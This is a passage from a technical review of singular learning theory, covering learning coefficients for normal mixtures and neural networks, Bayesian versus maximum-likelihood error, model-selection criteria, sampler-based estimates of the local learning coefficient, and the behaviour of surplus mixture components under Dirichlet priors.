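A regular model with $d$ parameters has error $d/(2n)$. The two-mean mixture has error $0.75/n$, half the $1.5/n$ that this formula gives. A single normal with a free mean has error $0.5/n$, so the surplus component adds two parameters but increases the error by only $0.25/n$, half as much as one regular parameter would. The reduction is larger in the 1999 paper's example, where a network of two tanh units with four weights has $\lambda=\tfrac23$ when the true function is zero, a third of $d/2=2$.

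This benefit depends on averaging over the posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, showed that a single random draw from the posterior has average error $(\lambda+\nu)/n$. The singular fluctuation $\nu$ is half the limit of the posterior variance of each observation's log-likelihood, summed over observations. In a regular model that contains the truth, $\nu=d/2$, so one draw has twice the error of the full average.

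On the training data, the averaged prediction scores better than the true distribution by $(2\nu-\lambda)/n$. The Gaussian mixture walk-through gives this gain as $\lambda/n$, which is correct when $\nu=\lambda$, as in regular models, but not in general. WAIC adds an estimate of $2\nu/n$ to the training loss, so its average matches that of the true error without needing $\lambda$. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same average. However, both deviate from this average in the opposite direction to the true error, so when a sample produces unusually good predictions, their error estimates tend to be unusually high.

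### A posterior without a Gaussian limit

In the original coordinates, the noise has no clear limit on the true parameter set. Dividing $K_n-K$ by $\sqrt K$ gives 0/0 there, and the value approached depends on the direction. Resolution solves this problem as well, because each direction of approach becomes a separate point in the new coordinates. With $t=nK$,

$$nK_n=t-\sqrt{2t}\,Z_n(u),$$

where $Z_n$ tends to a Gaussian process with variance 1 at the true parameters. For the mixture with one free mean, this is the process that Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat found in the limit of the likelihood-ratio statistic.

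The posterior then has a density proportional to

$$t^{\lambda-1}\exp\!\big(-t+\sqrt{2t}\,Z(u)\big)$$

over $t$ and the position $u$ on the resolved true set. Without the noise term, $t$ would follow a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda$, so typical posterior draws have a divergence of about $\lambda/n$. In a regular model the formula reduces to the usual Gaussian. In a singular one, the posterior stretches along the true set and puts more weight on directions that happen to fit the noise.

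The posterior also favours regions with more near-optimal volume. Levine explains that the free-energy expansion holds in a neighbourhood of any one true parameter, with a coefficient specific to that neighbourhood. In the two-mean mixture, the coefficient is $\tfrac34$ wherever the means coincide. At a parameter with $a=0$ and distinct means, $K$ behaves like $u^2+a^2$, so the coefficient is 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior odds against the region around such a parameter grow like $n^{1/4}$, so multiplying the sample size by 10,000 multiplies the odds by ten.

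For the mixture with one free mean, the preference for the crossing is even weaker. The crossing has the same $\lambda=\tfrac12$ as the rest of the two lines and differs only in its multiplicity. The posterior probability outside a fixed neighbourhood of the crossing falls like $1/\log n$, so halving it requires squaring the sample size. Accordingly, the plot of this posterior for 100 observations in the Gaussian mixture walk-through shows probability spread along both lines.

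*Patterning* (2026) uses the term internal model selection for the general tendency of Bayesian inference to favor solutions with a lower local coefficient among those with equal loss. If the losses differ, the posterior favors the region with the smallest $nL+\lambda\log n$, where $L$ is the region's lowest loss and $\lambda$ is its coefficient. Suppose one region has a loss higher by 0.01 but a coefficient lower by 2. It dominates until $0.01\,n=2\log n$, at about 1,460 observations, after which the region with the lower loss dominates. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives the same trade-off for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. These results are about the posterior, and Levine notes that it is an open question whether gradient descent also favors solutions with lower coefficients.

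A model can also behave as if it were singular when the truth is only close to a singularity. The walk-through used 100 observations from the one-free-mean model with $a=0.5$ and $\mu=0.3$, which is a regular case, but the posterior still stretched along the line $\mu=0$. Its summed variance of the log-likelihood was 0.73, far from the value of 2 that a regular model with two parameters approaches. This is only one simulated dataset, but we can estimate how many observations it would take to separate $a$ from $\mu$. The sample mean determines only their product $a\mu$, so separating them requires detecting that the variance is 1.0225 instead of 1, which takes about 16,000 observations at two standard errors.

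### Why maximum likelihood can do worse

Maximum likelihood picks the highest peak instead of averaging. Minimising $t-\sqrt{2t}\,Z(u)$ over $t$ gives $t=Z(u)^2/2$ where $Z$ is positive, and the minimum is then $-Z(u)^2/2$. The estimate moves to the direction $u$ where $Z$ is largest, so for bounded parameters

$$K(\hat w)\approx\frac1{2n}\Big(\sup_uZ(u)\Big)^2.$$

The estimate fits the training data better than the true distribution does, and it fits new data worse by the same amount.

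In a regular model, the squared supremum is chi-squared with $d$ degrees of freedom, so the average error is $d/(2n)$, the same as for Bayesian prediction. In a singular model, the supremum runs over every direction in which the model can leave the true set. The two methods then have different errors, because Bayesian prediction averages over these directions, whereas maximum likelihood chooses the one that best fits the noise.

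Whether this error is larger than a regular model's depends on the range of the parameters. For the mixture with one free mean, a very narrow range around $\mu=0$ leaves essentially one direction and its opposite, so the error is about $1/(2n)$, half that of a regular two-parameter model. A wider range adds nearly independent directions. The squared maximum of six independent standard normal variables averages 2.02, which is enough to raise the error above the regular $1/n$. The limiting error grows without bound as the range widens, for the same reason that Hartigan's statistic diverges. The leading term of the Bayesian prediction error is still $\lambda/n$ for every fixed bounded range.

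In normal mixtures, very distant component means matter only in enormous samples. In networks, the effect appears in smaller samples because two surplus tanh units can fit a spike to a single observation.

### The role of the prior

A prior that is positive and bounded near the true parameters affects the free energy only through the constant term, though this effect can still matter in small samples. A prior that vanishes at the true parameters changes the exponents $h_j$, and therefore $\lambda$.

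Jeffreys' prior is the main example. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(w)}$, which makes it independent of the coordinates used for the parameters, and it is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is singular. For the mixture with one free mean, expanding the density to second order in $\mu$ gives $\det I\approx\tfrac12a^2\mu^4$ near the crossing. The prior is then proportional to $a\mu^2$, so $h=1$ for $a$ and $h=2$ for $\mu$. With $K\approx\tfrac12a^2\mu^2$, the coordinates give

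$$\frac{1+1}{2}=1,\qquad\frac{2+1}{2}=\frac32.$$

This gives $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$, the same values as in a regular model with two parameters. The prior assigns just little enough probability near the singularity to cancel the extra volume there.

In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe proved that $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$ under Jeffreys' prior when the model contains the truth. For a network with one hidden layer, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m=1$, even if the true function needs fewer units. Jeffreys' prior therefore penalises surplus units as heavily as BIC does. This helps to identify the smallest correct model, but prediction error is higher than under a positive prior, which penalises surplus units less.

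Jeffreys' prior is also awkward to use for mixtures. The Fisher matrix has no closed form, so *Jeffreys priors for mixture estimation* (2017) approximates its entries numerically. It also cites Rubio and Steel, who showed that the prior for a two-component family with free means and scales leads to an improper posterior, one whose total probability is infinite.

### Conditions, and a truth outside the model

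The 1999 theorem requires a bounded parameter region, a smooth prior, a log-density that is analytic in the parameters, and a model that contains the true distribution. A function is analytic if its Taylor series converges to it near each point. Tanh networks with bounded inputs meet the analyticity condition, but ReLU networks do not because ReLU has a kink at zero, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

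Normal mixtures also fail the condition. If $\mu$ is not zero, the Taylor series of $K$ in $a$ diverges at $a=0$, because the moments of the density ratio grow too fast. The volume calculation still holds, since on a bounded region $K$ lies between two positive multiples of $a^2\mu^2$. More generally, Watanabe notes that the theory carries over if $K$ is an analytic function multiplied by a positive one. But if the means can be arbitrarily large, the noise term $A_n$ need not stay bounded, and the proof gives only the upper bound on the free energy.

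Real data rarely come from a distribution inside the model. Watanabe treats this case for a network with $H$ hidden units. Let $K_k$ be the smallest divergence from the truth that a network with $k$ units can achieve. A network of $H$ units can imitate each smaller network, and the volume around the imitations gives a bound:

$$\mathbb E[F_n]-nS\le\min_{0\le k\le H}\big[nK_k+\lambda_k\log n\big]+O(1).$$

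Here $\lambda_k$ is an upper bound on the learning coefficient when exactly $k$ units are needed to represent the truth. With one input, one output and no output bias, the bound is $\tfrac12(H+2k)$, so for fixed $H$ it rises by 1 with each additional unit needed.

The best $k$ grows with the sample size. Suppose $H=10$ and each additional unit cuts the remaining divergence to a quarter, starting from $K_0=0.1$. The best $k$ is then 1 for $n=100$, 2 for $n=1{,}000$ and 4 for $n=10{,}000$. The network behaves like a smaller model when data are scarce and uses more of its units as the sample grows. A regular model with the same 30 parameters has a penalty of $15\log n$ at every sample size. However, the formula is only an upper bound, and the corresponding bound on prediction error again assumes that the error has a regular expansion.

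The $\lambda/n$ law can also fail when the true distribution lies outside the model. Watanabe identifies a sufficient condition for the law, called renormalisability, which requires the excess loss of any nearby parameter to be at least a constant times the divergence between its distribution and the best one in the model. The condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular, but can fail otherwise.

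In the counterexample, the data follow a standard normal distribution in the plane, and the model is a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean $(a,\sqrt{a^4-a^2+1})$, where $a$ is the only parameter. The squared distance of this mean from the origin is $1+a^4$, so $a=0$ is best and the excess loss is $a^4/2$. The divergence between the model at $a$ and the model at $0$ is about $a^2/2$, which is much larger when $a$ is small. The noise in the log-likelihood is therefore of order $\sqrt n\,|a|$, while the expected log-likelihood falls by order $na^4$. These balance when $a$ is of order $n^{-1/6}$, so the excess loss of a posterior draw is of order $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$.

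The prediction averaged over the posterior has a lower loss than the best single parameter, by an amount of order $n^{-2/3}$. The model's means lie on a curve, and averaging over a stretch of it gives a mean slightly off the curve, on the side closer to the truth.

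## From 2003: learning coefficients computed for mixtures and networks, and estimated in trained models

The free-energy theorem replaces $d/2$ with the learning coefficient $\lambda$, but finding $\lambda$ requires analyzing each model's singularities. Yamazaki and Watanabe began this work for mixtures in 2003. They proved upper bounds on the free energy that are lower than its value for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

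One simple bound comes from leaving the surplus components empty. Suppose we fit $K$ normals with known covariances in $D$ dimensions, and the truth needs $K_0$ of them. The data then determine $K_0$ means and $K-1$ weights but not the means of the empty components, so

$$\lambda\le\tfrac12(K_0D+K-1),\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad\tfrac d2=\tfrac12(KD+K-1).$$

With $D=10$, $K=5$ and $K_0=2$, the bound is 12 and $d/2$ is 27.

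Watanabe's bound for a tanh network with $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and $K$ hidden units, of which the true function needs $K_0$, has the same form:

$$\lambda\le\tfrac12\big\{K_0(M+N+1)+(K-K_0)\min(M+1,N)\big\}.$$

All $M+N+1$ weights of a needed unit, including its bias, count toward the bound. A surplus unit has no effect if its $N$ output weights are zero, or if its $M$ input weights and bias are zero, and it adds only the smaller of $N$ and $M+1$ to the count. For one input, one output and three units, of which one is needed, the bound is $(3+2)/2=2.5$, compared with $d/2=4.5$.

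### Exact values

Aoyagi (2008) explains in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* that normal mixtures and tanh networks have the same type of singularity. Consider normals with variance 1 and means $b_j$, or tanh units with input weights $b_j$ and no biases, and let $a_j$ be the mixture weights or output weights. Expanding in powers of $b_j$ shows that the distribution depends on the parameters only through the sums $\sum_ja_jb_j^k$, where $k$ runs over all positive integers for normals and the odd ones for tanh units. The divergence $K(w)$ behaves like the sum of their squared errors.

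Aoyagi computed $\lambda$ exactly for mixtures with one-dimensional data and networks with one-dimensional inputs. It is a sum with one term for each true component or unit together with the surplus ones that merge with it. For networks, surplus units whose input weights shrink to zero add another term. The values in the table come from these results, Watanabe's bound, and an exact formula by Aoyagi and Watanabe for linear networks, which have no activation function. The tanh networks in the table have one input and one output, and the linear networks have ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs.

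| Fitted model | Truth | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two normals, variance 1 | one normal | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Three normals, variance 1 | one normal | 2.5 | 1 |
| Three tanh units with biases | one unit | 4.5 | at most 2.5 |
| Three tanh units without biases | one unit | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 tanh units without biases | zero | 100 | 5 |
| Linear network | zero | 100 | 37.5 |
| Linear network | matrix of rank 5 | 100 | 47 |
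| Linear network | matrix of rank 10 | 100 | 50 |

A linear network computes a product of two matrices, here a $10\times10$ matrix with 100 entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ is therefore only 50 even when the true matrix has full rank, and it is lower when the rank is lower. Aoyagi extended the formula to linear networks of any depth in 2024.

In the mixture, every surplus component adds $\tfrac14$ to $\lambda$, because mixture weights cannot be negative and the volume calculation for two free means therefore extends to any number of components. Aoyagi's formula agrees for the first two surplus components but gives less for later ones, because it allows negative weights, which let the components' second moments cancel. Ten normals fitted to data from one therefore have $\lambda=2.75$, not the 2 that the formula gives. A network's output weights can be negative, so the formula's value of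 5 for 100 tanh units is correct.

### Kurumadani's budget rule

Aoyagi's exact formula covers networks with one input and particular activation functions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for networks with any number of inputs and a wide range of smooth activation functions, including swish. These networks have one hidden layer and no biases.

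The bound works like a shopping trip. The budget is the number of input weights of the surplus units, $M(K-K_0)$. Each item is a term in the Taylor series of the output, and its price is the degree of that term. We buy the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of the last one, and may buy at most as many as the surplus units have output weights. Then

$$2\lambda\le(M+N)K_0+\text{number of items bought}.$$

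For a tanh network with one input and one output, divide the surplus units into successive groups of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is half the number of groups filled, counting a partly filled group as a fraction. Two surplus units fill the first group and a third of the second, so $\lambda=2/3$. One hundred surplus units fill exactly ten groups, since $1+3+\dots+19=100$, so $\lambda=5$.

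The contributions to the learning coefficient come from a trade-off between the volumes available to the input and output weights. Suppose the surplus input weights have size $t$. A term of degree $m$ then equals $t^m$ times a combination of output weights, so keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ confines that combination to a range of about $\sqrt\varepsilon/t^m$. Making $t$ smaller widens these ranges but leaves less volume for the input weights. The rule gives the exponent for the best choice of $t$.

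Surplus units can also merge with a needed one. With one output, the terms left to cancel then have orders 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the needed unit can produce the first-order term by adjusting its own input weight. For three tanh units of which one is needed, shrinking the surplus units gives $2\lambda\le2+\tfrac43$, while merging them gives $2\lambda\le3$. The second bound is exact, so $\lambda=1.5$. Merging gives a bound at least as low as shrinking does for up to nine surplus units, and shrinking gives the lower bound from ten onwards.

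The rule agrees with the known exact values for one input but can give values that are too high for more inputs. For the linear network with a true function of zero, it gives 50, while the exact value is 37.5. Kurumadani's proof covers only directions of the input weights in which the terms stay independent, and directions in which they become dependent can add volume.

*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows which singularities lower $\lambda$ in networks whose activation function is a power such as $z^2$. Let $D$ be the number of parameters minus the number of dimensions along which symmetries leave the function unchanged. If small weight changes can alter the function in $D$ independent ways at every true parameter, then $\lambda=D/2$. This holds even where separate branches of the set of functions cross, as in one example with $D=8$ and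 $\lambda=4$. If small weight changes can alter the function in only $r<D$ independent ways at a true parameter that uses the whole architecture, then $\lambda\le(D+r)/4$.

$\lambda$ can also drop where the set of functions is smooth. The network $ba^2x^2$ represents every multiple of $x^2$, so its functions form a straight line, but $\lambda$ falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac14$ when the true function is zero.

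### Choosing the number of components

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy without requiring $\lambda$. It uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Let $L_n(w)$ be the average of $-\log p(X_i\mid w)$ over the data, and $\mathbb E_\beta$ an average over this posterior. Then

$$F_n=\int_0^1\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta.$$

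For large samples, the average inside the integral exceeds the minimum of $nL_n$ by about $\lambda/\beta$. At $\beta=1/\log n$ the excess is $\lambda\log n$, the same as the penalty in the free energy. WBIC is the average at this $\beta$, so computing it takes only one sampling run.

However, tempering can change the shape of the posterior. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, found that the posterior reorganised abruptly as $\beta$ varied in a normal mixture, a low-rank regression and a neural network. With 1,000 observations, WBIC uses $\beta=0.145$, which leaves about as much information as 145 observations, so components that the full sample separates may merge.

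The singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC), which Drton and Martyn Plummer introduced in 2017, can be computed without sampling if the learning coefficients are known. The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. For a mixture of two normals with variance 1, $\lambda$ is $\tfrac34$ if the true distribution is a single normal and $\tfrac32$ if both components are necessary. sBIC averages the marginal likelihoods given by the possible values of $\lambda$, weighting each by the marginal likelihood of the corresponding model. The unknown marginal likelihoods appear on both sides, so one solves an equation for each model in turn.

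Suppose that a second component raises the maximum log-likelihood by 5 with 1,000 observations. Relative to a single normal, the two values of $\lambda$ give the mixture a marginal likelihood of 26 or 0.15. If $x$ is the sBIC value, then

$$x=\frac{26\times1+0.15\,x}{1+x},$$

so $x$ is about 4.7 and sBIC favours the mixture. BIC uses only the 0.15 and favours the single normal by nearly seven to one.

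WAIC estimates prediction error, so it is better suited to prediction than to choosing the number of components. On the scale of the total log-likelihood, an unnecessary second normal raises WAIC by only about 0.25 on average, whatever the sample size. WBIC and sBIC penalize the extra component by about $0.25\log n$, which eventually rules it out as the sample grows.

A Bayesian test can also control the rate of false alarms. Kariya and Watanabe compare the marginal likelihood of $(1-a)N(0,1)+aN(\mu,1)$ with that of $N(0,1)$. No other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the mixture more often on average over the prior. In their simplest case, $\mu=b/\sqrt n$ for a known $b$, and $a$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The ratio then approaches

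$$\int_0^1\exp\!\big(ab\,\xi-\tfrac12a^2b^2\big)\,da,$$

where $\xi$ is $\sqrt n$ times the sample mean. This is not a chi-squared limit, but for positive $b$ it increases with $\xi$, so the 5% test simply rejects when $\xi$ exceeds 1.645. For $b=3$ the ratio is then about 2.8. Choosing the mixture whenever the ratio exceeds 1 would give a false alarm in about 18% of samples. Kariya and Watanabe also derive a limit for the case in which both the mean and the variance are unknown.

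### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

No formula gives the learning coefficient of a trained transformer, so researchers estimate a local learning coefficient by sampling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it is defined by volume in the same way as $\lambda$, but counts only weight settings near the trained weights $w^*$.

Lau and colleagues turned the calculation behind WBIC into an estimator that works for large networks:

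1. Record the average loss $L(w^*)$ of the trained network on $n$ examples.
2. Starting from $w^*$, repeat the update

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{2}\big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\big]+\sqrt\eta\,z,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\eta$ is the step size. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$.

3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest to obtain $\bar L$.
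4. Compute $\hat\lambda=n\beta\,(\bar L-L(w^*))$.

The standard choice is again $\beta=1/\log n$. With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 1,086, so if the sampled weights have an average loss 0.01 higher than $w^*$, the estimate is 10.9.

A quadratic loss shows what the estimator counts. If the loss has curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$, the sampled weights have variance $1/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$ in that direction, and

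$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

A sharply curved direction contributes almost $\tfrac12$, and a flat one contributes nothing. But if $\gamma$ dominates in every direction, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, a familiar measure of flatness.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites applications of the method and related methods to large language models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. In smaller transformers, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages. According to Kurumadani, many of these stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's internal computations. Wang and colleagues (2025) varied only selected weights to follow how individual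 attention heads specialise.

The evidence from the largest models is harder to interpret. The *Bridging* paper points out that earlier studies at this scale had no independently identified mechanism to compare with, had no standard for how far the sampler should move the weights, and had not separated the estimate from the Fisher information. This matters because, according to the quadratic formula, the estimate gives no information beyond the curvatures if the sampler stays where the loss is quadratic.

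### Testing the sampler against exact values

The most direct way to check estimates of $\lambda$ is to compare them with exact values. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues built an algorithm that computes $\lambda$ exactly at a given point for two-parameter models whose divergence behaves like a polynomial.

The algorithm plots each term $x^iy^j$ of the polynomial at the point $(i,j)$ and draws the Newton polygon, the boundary of the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal meets this boundary at a point $(\delta,\delta)$, and usually $\lambda=1/\delta$. For $x^2+y^4$, this gives $\delta=\tfrac43$ and $\lambda=\tfrac34$.

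The polygon can give the wrong $\lambda$. The polynomial $(x-y^2)^2$ has the same polygon, but replacing $x$ by $x+y^2$ turns the polynomial into $x^2$, for which $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The algorithm detects such cases, makes the substitution and draws the polygon again. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that it repeats this fewer than $(d_y+\tfrac12)d_x$ times, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the polynomial's degrees in $x$ and $y$.

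They then tested the sampler on networks that apply the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer and square the values between layers. The true function was zero.

| Layers | Exact $\lambda$ | Sampling estimate | Estimate too low by |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

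The estimates rank the networks correctly, but their values are increasingly inaccurate. The sampler probably did not move far enough. With a step size of 0.00001, noise moves each parameter only a few tenths in 10,000 steps, whereas the flat region around zero widens with depth. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one setting throughout, so better tuning might reduce the error. These networks are also unusually degenerate. But sampling is not guaranteed to converge, and for a large network there is usually no exact value to check the estimate against. In reply, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites studies in which the method recovered information about the local geometry.

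### The coefficient during grokking

A network groks when it generalises abruptly, long after fitting its training data. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the learning coefficient throughout this process. Their network had 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, and it learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs.

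Across 100 random seeds, training accuracy rose quickly while validation accuracy stayed low. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply, even though the estimator used only training data. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one. With higher learning rates, the peak was lower and the delay before the network generalised was shorter.

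Their formulas support this account less well than the measurements do. For the generalising network they give $\lambda=\tfrac12\times1024\times158=80{,}896$. For memorisation they give between 2,782.5 and 27,136, so the generalising solution would be the more complex one. The comparison is also unequal, because the memorising values are calculated with the input weights frozen. Cullen and colleagues allow that $\lambda$ could be lower if the generalising network effectively uses fewer units, but the network would have to use fewer than 344 of its 1,024 units for $\lambda$ to fall below even the upper memorising value.

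The value of 80,896 is too high for this task. The formula takes $\lambda$ to be half the number of independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function. With 2,809 inputs and 53 outputs, the function consists of 148,877 numbers, so by this definition $\lambda$ can be at most about 74,439. The formula exceeds this limit because it also counts changes that don't affect the output for any possible input. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew linearly with both the modulus and the width, as the formula predicts, but this supports the formula's scaling but not its values.

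Cullen and colleagues recommend looking only at relative changes, and their sampler settings are a further reason to do so. They used $n\beta=30$ instead of the standard value of about 160, and $\gamma=5$. Each chain had 100 warm-up steps and 600 draws. With their step size of 0.0001, a chain takes about 4,000 steps to lose most of its dependence on its starting point along a flat direction.

They also tracked the sum of the curvatures, which rose and fell with the estimated coefficient until the network generalised. After that, the sum increased while the coefficient kept falling, so the coefficient is not just a rescaled version of the sum. But the quadratic formula allows the same divergence, since a few directions can become much sharper while many others become flat. The experiment therefore does not show that the estimator detects anything beyond curvature.

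### From the posterior to gradient descent

A more basic objection is that Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian posterior as the number of observations grows, whereas training follows one path through the weights on a fixed dataset. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* gives the supporters' answer, which is to treat the neighbourhood of the current weights as a small Bayesian model. The coefficient then describes the landscape around those weights, however training reached them. This justifies using the coefficient as a measurement, but it does not explain why training should move towards lower values.

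Noise in the training steps is one possible link between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. Under some conditions, gradient descent on small batches approximately samples from a tempered posterior. Cullen and colleagues rely on this to connect the two, but they acknowledge that a complete connection is still missing.

Plateaus are another difficulty, because training often pauses near saddles but the local coefficient is defined at a minimum. Near a saddle some directions lower the loss, so the volume of settings that do at least as well does not shrink to zero. Levine suggests counting only settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, and testing the idea on deep linear networks. When training starts from small weights, these networks learn the target matrix one component at a time. The conjecture is that the coefficient rises by a step each time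 the loss falls by a step. In grokking, the estimated coefficient falls while training accuracy stays constant, so a theory of training would have to explain both patterns.

It is also unclear whether solutions with a low coefficient use mechanisms that people can understand. Networks trained on modular addition often learn to represent numbers as waves, with a single frequency in each hidden unit. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the lowest local coefficient must have this form, apart from units that contribute nothing. The smallest case Levine leaves open is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

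## From 2011: whether surplus mixture components empty or merge in the posterior

A surplus component fits the data equally well with weight zero or as a duplicate of a true component. A Bayesian posterior usually settles on one of these outcomes, and the prior on the weights determines which. The standard prior is the Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to

$$\pi_1^{\alpha-1}\,\pi_2^{\alpha-1}\cdots\pi_K^{\alpha-1}.$$

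At $\alpha=1$, all sets of weights are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes weights near zero more likely, and a larger $\alpha$ favours equal weights.

In 2011, Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved what happens when each component has $d$ parameters and the fit has more components than the truth:

- If $\alpha<d/2$, the surplus components empty. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the posterior probability that their total weight is below $n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$ tends to 1.
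- If $\alpha>d/2$, the surplus components keep weight and duplicate true ones.

The theorem also allows a different $\alpha$ for each component, provided that all lie on the same side of $d/2$. If they lie on both sides, the outcome depends on their values and on the number of surplus components. In a regular model, by contrast, the influence of the prior disappears as the sample grows.

### Comparing two volumes

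The threshold follows from the volume formula for the free energy. Suppose we fit two components to data from a one-component distribution. We then compare the prior probabilities of the two ways to bring the divergence below about $1/n$.

For component 2 to be empty, component 1 must match the truth to within $n^{-1/2}$ in each of its $d$ parameters, which has prior probability of order $n^{-d/2}$. The weight $a$ of component 2 must also be below about $n^{-1/2}$, but its parameters can take any values. The prior density of a small weight is proportional to $a^{\alpha-1}$, so the condition on $a$ contributes a factor $n^{-\alpha/2}$.

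To merge the components, the weighted average of their parameters must match the truth to within $n^{-1/2}$, which again has probability of order $n^{-d/2}$. Their difference only has to be below about $n^{-1/4}$, because first-order effects cancel. This contributes a factor $n^{-d/4}$. The total probabilities are therefore of order

$$n^{-(d/2+\alpha/2)}\ \text{for emptying}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{-(d/2+d/4)}\ \text{for merging}.$$

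Emptying a surplus component adds $\alpha/2$ to the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy, and merging it with another adds $d/4$. The posterior therefore concentrates on emptying when $\alpha<d/2$ and on merging when $\alpha>d/2$. For two normals with variance 1 and a uniform prior on the weight, the total coefficients are 1 for emptying and $\tfrac34$ for merging, the same values found earlier for the mixture with both means free.

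The threshold rises with $d$ because a duplicate has to match every parameter of a true component. A normal component with unknown mean and covariance has 2 parameters in one dimension, 5 in two and 9 in three, so the thresholds are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. Under the uniform prior, $\alpha=1$, surplus components therefore empty in two or more dimensions, but in one dimension the prior is on the threshold. In one dimension with known variance, the threshold is $\tfrac12$, so surplus components merge under the uniform prior.

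### How the weight is distributed

The volume argument also gives the shape of the posterior for the weight when components merge. As in the earlier calculation for two free means, each of the $d$ differences between the components can range over a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. Multiplying these widths by the prior density gives a posterior density for $a$ proportional to

$$[a(1-a)]^{\alpha-1-d/2}.$$

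For $\alpha>d/2$ this is a beta distribution that does not narrow as $n$ grows, so more data will not determine how merged components share the weight. With $d=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the density is proportional to $1/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, which is lowest at $a=\tfrac12$ and highest near 0 and 1, so the components need not share the weight evenly. One of the two has less than a tenth of the weight with probability 41%.

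For $\alpha<d/2$, the area under this curve is infinite near 0 and 1, so the probability collects there and one component empties. At $\alpha=d/2$, Rousseau and Mengersen had no definite result but conjectured that the posterior has no stable limit. The formula gives a density proportional to $1/(a(1-a))$ down to weights of about $n^{-1/2}$, so even the order of magnitude of the surplus weight is uncertain. With a million observations, the smaller weight is about as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.5.

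Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, show both outcomes on measurements of enzyme activity. They fitted three normals with unknown means and variances, then added a fourth. With $\alpha=4$, above the threshold of 1, a component with weight 0.61 and mean 0.19 split into two, with weights 0.38 and 0.23 and means 0.16 and 0.26. With $\alpha=0.5$, the fit instead gained a component with weight 0.012 that covered the largest observations. All three fitted densities were similar. But the split also captured some skewness in the data, so the fourth component may not have been surplus.

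### A thousand observations from one normal

Ordinary samplers may fail to show either outcome. In *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models*, Ascolani, Manildo and Zanella (2026) drew 1,000 observations from $N(2,1)$ and fitted two normals with variance 1 and unknown means. Here $d=1$, so the threshold is $\tfrac12$. They used $\alpha=1$, for which the posterior should keep both components, and $\alpha=0.1$, for which one should be nearly empty. Either component can be the nearly empty one, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the share of observations in component 1 should be close to 0 or 1.

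They compared two samplers, each with 300 runs of 100,000 updates. The standard Gibbs sampler picks an observation at random and reassigns it to a component. When the components nearly coincide, the share of component 1 is about equally likely to rise or fall at each update, so it follows a random walk.

The new sampler picks a pair of components and proposes to move an observation from one to the other. It keeps the same direction for this pair until it rejects a proposal, then reverses. Since moving one observation between nearly identical components hardly changes the posterior probability, the sampler rejects few such proposals and can transfer many observations in a row.

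Ascolani and colleagues started the runs from configurations that should be unlikely under the posterior. According to the text, all observations started in one component for $\alpha=1$ and were divided at random for $\alpha=0.1$, but a figure caption gives the reverse. The new sampler reached the expected distribution for both values of $\alpha$, while the Gibbs sampler stayed near its starting point. The number of occupied components in the Gibbs sampler's output would therefore mainly reflect the starting configuration.

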